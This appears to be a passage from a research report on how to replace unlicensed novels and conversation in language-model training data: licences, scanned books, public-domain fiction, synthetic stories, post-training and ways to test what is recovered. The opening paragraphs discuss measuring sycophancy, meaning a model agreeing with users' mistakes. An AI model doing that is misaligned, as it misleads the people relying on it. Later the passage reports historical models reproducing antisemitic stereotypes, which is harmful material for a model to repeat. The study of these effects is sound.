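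Removing dialogue could still affect sycophancy in either direction. Shapira and colleagues' formula includes the factor p(1 − p), so preference training raises the rate of agreeing with mistakes more slowly when that rate starts near zero. If the model without dialogue agreed with mistakes 2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and the ordinary model 20%, the same reward difference would initially raise the ordinary model's rate about eight times as fast. But removing dialogue could also make a model more sycophantic, because a model trained on few examples of people holding their ground in an argument might be less likely to disagree with a user.

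A fair test should compare how user objections affect answers in which the two models are equally confident, because the replacement text could change confidence too. If research papers replaced the forum threads, the model might become more confident in its science answers and change fewer of them for that reason alone. The researcher should also send a neutral reply, such as "Please give your final answer", to check that the model trained without dialogue can handle a second turn. Some objections should follow wrong answers, which the model ought to reconsider, because otherwise a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

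Each model also needs two versions of post-training, one using example answers written by people and one using answers written by an existing assistant. If both models become sycophantic only when trained on the assistant's answers, those answers caused the sycophancy, and restoring the missing dialogue to the pretraining data would do little to remove it.

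## Replacing the missing fiction and dialogue

A developer who can't use unlicensed novels and conversations can pay for recent ones, use old ones, have a language model write new ones, or try to use post-training to make up for the loss. Only paying brings back the same kind of text. The other options are far cheaper, but there is little evidence that they restore the same abilities.

### Licensed books

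Hardly any public licences cover novels. In 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the five largest trade publishers to license books for AI training. Bloomberg identified the licensee as Microsoft. Publishers Weekly (2024) reports a fee of $5,000 per title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. The licensee agreed to limit word-for-word reproduction and not to train on pirated books.

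HarperCollins described the deal as covering only older non-fiction, so the price is only a rough guide to what a novel would cost. However, the author Daniel Kibblesmith received an offer for a picture book, *Santa's Husband*, and called the offer "abominable". One literary agent pointed out that nobody can untrain a model, so it's also unclear what happens after three years.

Most of the other deals concern academic books. Wiley earned $49 million from AI licences in its 2026 financial year, according to a Publishers Weekly article quoted in Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). Penguin Random House and Macmillan have joined a Google partnership that lets readers ask questions about their e-books, but it isn't described as a training licence. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training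 is disappearing from AI licensing deals. Created by Humans, a marketplace for individual authors, may suit novelists better. Its founder expects payments of hundreds to thousands of dollars per deal, according to Poets & Writers' *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off*.

Whether authors can refuse to let their books be used for AI training depends on their publisher. HarperCollins let them choose. The Bookseller describes concern that writers at some academic publishers had no way to opt out, while Cambridge University Press sought permission from 20,000 authors. The Authors Guild offers model contract clauses that prohibit AI use without the author's consent. Some novelists also use the copyright page to forbid training. *Don't train your model on my novel* finds such statements in a sizeable minority of recent books but considers them probably unenforceable.

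A collective licence would save a developer from negotiating over each novel. The Express Tribune reports that British writers' and publishers' organisations have been developing one, and that 81% of the writers they surveyed supported the idea if it ensured payment and transparency. In December 2026 there was still no collective body to license French books for AI use, according to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026).

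### Purchased books

Despite these refusals, a company can still buy a printed novel and scan it, which Judge Alsup found lawful. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year, according to a Washington Post article excerpted by Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. That is probably around $10 a book. The Publisher lists Meta and Apple as having started scanning projects in 2025, and 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* followed a book to an Amazon warehouse where workers cut off bindings before scanning. Court documents allege that Apple expanded its project after finding it cheaper than licensing e-books, according to The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training in US*.

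These companies may not be looking for novels in particular. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company 2077AI asked for a quote on 3,001 titles, mostly recent academic books on subjects such as business, engineering and medicine. The company didn't confirm that it wanted them for AI training.

### The cost of 2% fiction

Suppose a one-trillion-token corpus contains no fiction, and a developer wants novels to make up 2% of it. That takes 20 billion tokens. A 100,000-word novel has about 133,000 tokens, so the developer needs about 150,000 novels. Books3 contained fewer than half that many works of fiction, if a third of its books were fiction.

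| Source | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Licences at the HarperCollins price | $5,000 per novel for three years | $750 million |
| Licences through an authors' marketplace | $500 per novel | $75 million |
| Printed books, bought and scanned | $20 per novel | $3 million |
| Stories written by a language model | $1 per million tokens | $20,000 |

Only the first price comes from an actual licence. The $500 is near the bottom of the range Created by Humans expects, and the last two prices are illustrative. The Anthropic settlement paid roughly $3,000 per book to compensate authors for past piracy, so it is not a useful guide to licence prices.

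Using each novel four times would cut the number needed to 37,500 and the cost at the HarperCollins price to about $188 million. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on the whole trillion tokens would cost far less, under $100,000 for roughly 29,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour. Hardly anyone would pay the full licence price for one such model, but a large company could spread the cost over every model it trained during the three-year licence.

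### Licensed conversation

Forum conversations are easier to license than novels because one company controls millions of them. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. Reddit didn't need to ask each user, since its terms give it a broad licence to their posts. Three years of access at that rate would cost $180 million, which is less than a quarter of the bill for 150,000 novels but still more than a university could afford.

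### Public-domain fiction

Many old novels are free to use. *Massively More Training Text* describes a Harvard collection of nearly a million public-domain books, about five times as many as Books3. If a fifth of the collection were novels (a guess), it would contain more than the 150,000 novels in the budget, although not all would be in English.

Several groups have trained models entirely on historical text, which shows the effect of old language in an extreme form. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, about 98% of it from Harvard's books. They compared TypewriterLM with other historical models, including talkie, and with two modern ones. Scores are percentages, and random guessing would score about 25%.

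| Model | Latest text | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 36.1 | 43.3 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9 | 77.4 |

talkie does about as well on HellaSwag as a modern model one eighth its size. Old language is only one possible reason. Scanned books contain recognition errors, the models trained on different amounts of text, and HellaSwag's everyday activities include some that didn't exist in 1930.

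talkie's developers made a fairer comparison by training a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, the filtered web collection. *Introducing talkie* reports that the historical model underperformed its twin on standard tests. The comparison still mixes the age of the text with its type, since FineWeb consists of web pages and talkie's corpus doesn't. Comparing novels from 1900 with novels from 2020 would separate the two.

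Models trained on old text can also reproduce its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained only on text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock antisemitic figure, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Because the prompt raised the subject, this shows only that the model can produce the prejudice when prompted. The researchers recommend against giving the public unfiltered chat access to the models. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model trained on classical Chinese reproduces its sources' offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

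These are worst cases, because the models had no modern text. If old novels supplied 2% of an otherwise modern corpus, the model would still learn current language and attitudes from blogs and news. But it might associate fiction with Victorian manners, and make a nurse in a story more deferential than a nurse in a blog. A developer could leave out the worst books, but removing every novel with an unpleasant view of women or foreigners would remove a large share of nineteenth-century novels.

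Old books are also a poor source of conversation. TypewriterLM's corpus includes a collection of early English dialogues with only 670,000 tokens. Its court proceedings and parliamentary debates total 232 million tokens, but they are far more formal than conversation between friends, so novels would have to supply nearly all the informal talk.

### Synthetic stories and dialogues

Language models can write modern fiction at almost no cost, but it is hard to get thousands of different stories from them because a model given the same request repeatedly tends to reuse the same plots. TinyStories (Eldan and Li, 2023) addressed this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a random verb, noun and adjective for each story, and sometimes a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. The stories used words a small child would know. Models with fewer than ten million parameters learned to write fluent stories from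 them, although models of that size trained on ordinary text struggle to produce a coherent paragraph.

SODA, from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, used a similar method to generate conversations. It started with simple facts from a large database in the ATOMIC family about social life, such as why somebody might apologise. A language model expanded each fact into a short narrative with named characters, then turned the narrative into a dialogue. This produced about 1.5 million dialogues.

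Feng and colleagues compared synthetic dialogue directly with real talk, though only in very small models. They used the recordings of 20 families and TinyDialogues, a set of conversations between children and caregivers written by GPT-4. Scores on tests of word meaning and world knowledge improved more with additional synthetic text than with additional recordings. But they had up to 200 million words of synthetic text and fewer than three million tokens of recordings, so the two trends cover very different amounts of data. GPT-4's dialogues also contain varied situations and tidy explanations, whereas a tired parent may repeat the same short command many times. The result suggests that synthetic dialogue can teach facts more efficiently than real talk, but it doesn't show that synthetic dialogue teaches how people behave.

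Synthetic text also helps larger models, in moderation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Feiyang Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on one part model-rewritten web text and two parts ordinary web text could reach the same prediction loss five to ten times faster than one trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave worse results on many kinds of text. The moral education material of Maini and colleagues and the stories about well-behaved AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining* also measurably improved models' conduct, but neither experiment tested whether synthetic stories could replace novels.

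#### Loss of variety

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories. Readers rated the stories more highly when the writers could get ideas from GPT-4, but those stories resembled one another more than the stories by people working alone. Russo and colleagues found the same kind of narrowing in moral reasons. If a model wrote all the replacement fiction, the characters would probably appeal to the same few values.

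Repeated training on model output makes this worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains on text from the previous one, rare content disappears first. One generation of synthetic stories, at 2% of a corpus, is unlikely to harm a model in general. But those stories would be the only fiction in its training data, and unusual characters are what fiction adds to blogs and news. A developer could add variety by starting each story from a different public-domain plot or real event.

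#### Whose text it is

A model that writes convincing modern fiction has almost certainly trained on modern fiction, usually without a licence. Kandpal and colleagues left model-written text out of the Common Pile because it is unclear whether its creators can license it freely. Commercial developers also often forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output. Synthetic stories may therefore be acceptable to a company that wants only to avoid copying particular novels, but not to one that promises its training data is free of disputed text.

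That second company could have Comma write the stories. However, Comma was trained on very little modern fiction, so its stories could contain only what it had learned from old novels, wikis and technical forums. They might present that knowledge in a more useful form, but they couldn't add knowledge of people that was missing from all of those sources.

### Post-training

Example conversations are the easiest substitute for dialogue, and a model can learn the format from very few. Luo and colleagues built a set of only 1,030 examples for TypewriterLM, of which 30 were conversations with several turns. Half of these conversations came from parliamentary debates and the rest from catechisms and literary exchanges, including some by Dickens. To keep out modern vocabulary, a program rejected answers containing words that weren't in the historical source, except for a short list of function words.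 The resulting models were comparable with other historical models that had learned from modern assistants.

talkie took a less strict route. Its developers extracted examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, then used a language model as the judge in preference training, according to talkie-lm. Luo and colleagues object that training of this kind inevitably brings in modern language and behaviour. For a historian that is contamination. For a developer whose only novels are from 1900, it would be welcome, because it means that post-training can update a model's manner after pretraining is over.

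However, it is easier to teach a model a manner than a skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. People at first rated the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but on tasks the examples hardly covered, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT. The models had learned to sound confident and well organised without becoming much more accurate. Example conversations could similarly teach a model to write "that must have been hard for you" without helping it work out why someone is upset.

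However, some evidence suggests that later training can partly make up for the missing data. Instruction tuning halved the gap between the two Norwegian models trained from scratch with and without copyrighted works, and some researchers have brought out theory of mind by rewarding correct answers. Zhou and colleagues cite ToMA, in which training a model to infer mental states and look ahead in a conversation made it better at pursuing social goals. But they caution that it's unclear how well training on dialogues such as SODA's transfers to new tasks. Except in the Norwegian case, the starting models had presumably trained on plenty of novels and forums.

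A developer can also leave the model unchanged and, when it answers a question, give it notes on what each character saw and thought. Zhou and colleagues' notes of this kind raised the average score of seven models on FANToM from 39% to 50%. The notes don't have to come from a stronger model, since o3-mini's notes raised o1's score on a reworded set of false-belief stories from 83.5% to 94.3%. Notes help only with a skill the models already have in part. A model trained without fiction might write poor notes, which would then mislead it.

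### Checking for ability as well as style

All these substitutes can make a model sound as if it had read novels. To find out whether it has also regained the ability, a researcher needs three models with identical post-training: one trained on recent novels, one trained on neutral text instead, and one trained on the substitute. If F, N and S are their scores on a test, then

recovery = (S − N) / (F − N).

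A recovery of 0 means the substitute did no better than neutral text, and 1 means it did as well as the novels. The researcher should calculate recovery separately for style and for ability. In this invented example, the style score is how often readers mistake the model's dialogue for a published novel's.

| Test | Recent novels (F) | Neutral text (N) | Substitute (S) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
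| Style of dialogue | 60 | 30 | 57 | 0.90 |
| Paired belief stories | 72 | 64 | 66 | 0.25 |

Here the substitute restored nearly all of the style but only a quarter of the ability. The measure is reliable only if novels made a clear difference, because if F and N are two points apart, chance could produce almost any value.

*Chronologic* (2026) makes a similar separation in testing models that imitate the past. A model might have to answer as an American fashion writer of the 1870s, and the benchmark evaluates whether the answer is accurate, fits that writer's social position and matches the style of the period. A test for replacement fiction could have a model continue a scene in which a widow hides her debts from her son, then score the prose separately from whether the son acts only on what he knows.

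Tests should also present the same social problem in forms that don't resemble the substitute data. A misunderstanding from a short story can be rewritten as a witness statement, a series of text messages or a plain list of events. If a model trained on synthetic stories follows the misunderstanding only in the story version, it has probably learned how such stories usually go.

The test must not share a source with the substitute, either. SODA was built from a dataset related to ATOMIC, the source for SocialIQA, so a model trained on SODA could do well on SocialIQA and still fail to understand a newly written argument between two sisters. Questions written by people about situations that appear in neither the novels nor the substitute would be a much better test.
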